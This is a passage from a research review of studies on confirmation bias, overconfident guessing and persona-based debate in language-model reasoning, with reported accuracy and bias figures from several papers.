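Shared biases include stereotypes and a preference for whatever answer the model already favours. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this preference from the probability a model gave each option before it reasoned. They then had the model write out its reasoning and choose again.

When Mistral-7B strongly favored one answer to a common-sense question at first, its reasoning was more likely to support that answer. The reasoning was also shorter and included less about why the other options were wrong. Accuracy on these questions was 71.1% without reasoning and 69.0% with it. On a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

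Confident answers are often right, so keeping one isn't necessarily a bias. In a more informative experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one model the reasoning of another that had reached a different answer. On common-sense questions, models followed the other's reasoning about half the time when their own first preference was strong, and about 80% of the time when it was weak. But the experiment did not separate good reasoning from bad, so the models may sometimes have been right to keep their answers.

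These results suggest that an objection has less influence when the model already leans strongly the other way, as with people who discount facts that go against their first preference. The models failed to correct that preference, but there is only weak evidence that they amplified it. They had 7 or 8 billion parameters and wrote a single line of reasoning. Wan and colleagues note that they did not study models that switch between thoughts.

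Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found something closer to amplification in longer traces. They asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to a search engine. On one question set, the share of questions gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high reasoning effort. Of the new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

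In one trace, gpt-oss-20b invented supporting details as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, although the answer was wrong. Later voices in such a trace do little checking, and their agreement makes a guess look better supported than it is.

This did not happen in every model. On the same question set, wrong answers fell by more than 12 points in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Longer thinking therefore seems to make some models guess more often and others less often.

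Zhao, Hooi and Ng also report that wrong answers first appear 17.2% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. These percentages don't show that the model settles on a wrong answer sooner, because the high-effort traces are over eight times as long. If the traces that end in wrong answers lengthen by a similar factor, the wrong answer first appears about three times as many tokens into the trace at high effort.

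### A bias that thinking nearly removed

The best evidence that a trace can correct a bias comes from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which gave models rules about invented things, then added facts one at a time. In a simplified example, a model is told that dorrins normally hum and that Veb is a dorrin, so it should answer that Veb presumably hums. If it is then told that Veb is an exception, it should change its answer from yes to no.

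The researchers measured confirmation bias among cases where the model had just answered yes:

gap = accuracy when the new fact supports yes − accuracy when the new fact defeats it.

Thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on this kind of problem from 67 percentage points to 0.8. On a related task about categories and their members, it reduced the gap from 30 points to about 7. This is a clear correction, much larger than anything in Kraishan's results. The task may explain the difference, because the prompt contained every rule and fact the model needed to work out the right answer step by step. Common-sense questions and management decisions give a model fewer ways to check its answer.

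But reasoning was not enough for GPT-5-mini, which also had a gap of 67 points on the first task. When a new fact should have reversed its "yes" answer, it answered correctly only 20.3% of the time. When asked immediately afterwards what effect the fact had, it correctly said 95.4% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion. A model can evidently identify an objection without changing its answer, which is also how a trace loses a minority consideration.

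The measure may also overstate bias. A model that always answered yes would have a gap of 100 points without evaluating any evidence unevenly, so some of the measured bias could be a habit of repeating the last answer. Sadhu and colleagues tested only two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B.

### Several perspectives in one response

Researchers have asked single models to play several people since at least 2023, when *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* described a method in which a leading persona proposes a solution and consults the others. In *Town Hall Debate Prompting* (2025), Sandwar, Jain and colleagues reported that a debate among five personas improved GPT-4o's accuracy on logic puzzles. These methods are meant to produce better solutions, and a method that improves puzzle-solving does not necessarily reduce bias.

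Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, come closest to a direct test. One of their comparison prompts told the model to remove bias from its answer by thinking from the perspectives of both groups in the question, all in one response. Another told it only to remove bias. The table gives average bias scores in points, with accuracy in brackets:

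| Model and question set | Ordinary prompt | Told to remove bias | Told to remove bias by taking both perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, BBQ | 7.4 (75.0%) | 7.8 (75.1%) | 8.3 (69.8%) |
| Llama 70B, BBQ | 3.1 (89.3%) | 1.4 (83.2%) | 1.4 (74.1%) |
| Qwen 7B, part of BBQ | 8.3 (86.5%) | 6.9 (86.2%) | 7.7 (85.8%) |
| Llama 8B, StereoSet | 16.5 (23.8%) | 13.2 (24.7%) | 12.4 (19.5%) |
| Qwen 7B, StereoSet | 19.8 (50.3%) | 16.7 (58.5%) | 18.7 (52.8%) |

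Compared with the ordinary prompt, taking both perspectives reduced bias in four of the five cases and slightly increased it in one. The second column is the fairer baseline because it includes the same request to remove bias. Compared with that baseline, adding the perspectives increased bias in three cases, made almost no difference in one and reduced it in one. It also lowered accuracy in all five.

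These were not reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues did not compare response lengths. A model told to consider two perspectives also may not write two voices that answer each other. Even so, the results give little reason to think that several perspectives in one response correct a bias by themselves.

### Personas that answer one another

Chen and colleagues' own method gives the personas separate turns. For the question about the phone, the personas would be a grandfather, a grandson and a neutral member of the public. Each first answers alone, then in each of three rounds reads all three answers and revises its own. The model then drops the personas and gives a final answer. This takes 13 calls per question, so it resembles a small debate more than a single trace.

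| Method, with Llama 8B on BBQ | Bias on ambiguous questions | Bias on questions with evidence | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 7.8 | 7.1 | 75.0% |
| Answer, then a request to remove bias | 3.7 | 10.2 | 82.1% |
| Debate without personas | 3.4 | 11.8 | 83.2% |
| Debate with three personas | 2.8 | 8.8 | 89.1% |

On ambiguous questions, the personas corrected most of the bias, but a single request to reconsider reduced it about four fifths as much. On questions with evidence, all three methods were more biased than one ordinary answer, though the personas added the least bias. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the personas reduced bias on both kinds of question, from 4.1 to 0.3 points on ambiguous ones and from 2.1 to 0.7 on those with evidence.

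Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the improvement. In the same test, the 8-billion-parameter model's average bias was 7.8 points with a vote over 15 ordinary answers and 5.6 points with the personas. Both methods used the same number of calls, but the comparison did not control for the length of the text. The personas were also instructed to avoid bias, and the prompts for the ordinary answers did not include those instructions in the same form.

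Without the neutral persona, average bias rose from 5.6 to 7.5 points and accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.8%. The two remaining personas, from opposing groups, were about as biased as a single ordinary answer. Removing the third persona also cut the number of calls from 13 to 9, so the worse results may partly reflect less computation. Chen and colleagues note that exchanges between two contrasting personas amplified gender bias in earlier work by Borah and Mihalcea (2024).

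A persona can also affect different biases differently. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), one sentence that made gpt-oss-120B less agreeable slightly reduced its anchoring but reversed the direction of its framing effect. Adding a sceptical voice to a trace might therefore reduce one bias and create another.

### When the question supplies the bias

A bias can also come from the wording of a question, which every voice in a trace reads. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, rewrote factual questions to suggest an answer. For example, they asked which health risks scientists had proved for the flavouring MSG, which presupposes that there are some. They then counted how often a model answered correctly with a neutral wording and with two leading ones.

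On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 29.9% of questions correctly under all three wordings. When four copies of it debated, the score fell to 12.1%. Llama 8B's score fell from 4.4% to 2.0%. Nearly all the debate percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 99, which suggests that Kim and Torr ran the debates on a small part of the 817 questions, so the comparison is rough. On a set of yes-or-no questions, debate slightly improved two models and made Llama worse.

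This amplification occurs among separate copies, as in the biased consensus that other groups of agents reach, so it applies to traces only by analogy. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) similarly found that debate amplified agents' biases in the first round when they evaluated answers, with little sign of recovery later.

Kim and Torr had more success by changing the model's internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that separated leading questions from their opposites, pushed the model along it by several amounts, and combined the resulting predictions at every token. With this method, Mistral was right under all three wordings 59.1% of the time on TruthfulQA. Most of the other results also improved, though Llama's fell from 59.0% to 49.9% on a broad multiple-choice test. The combined versions of the model exchanged no messages, so these gains did not come from arguments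 between them.
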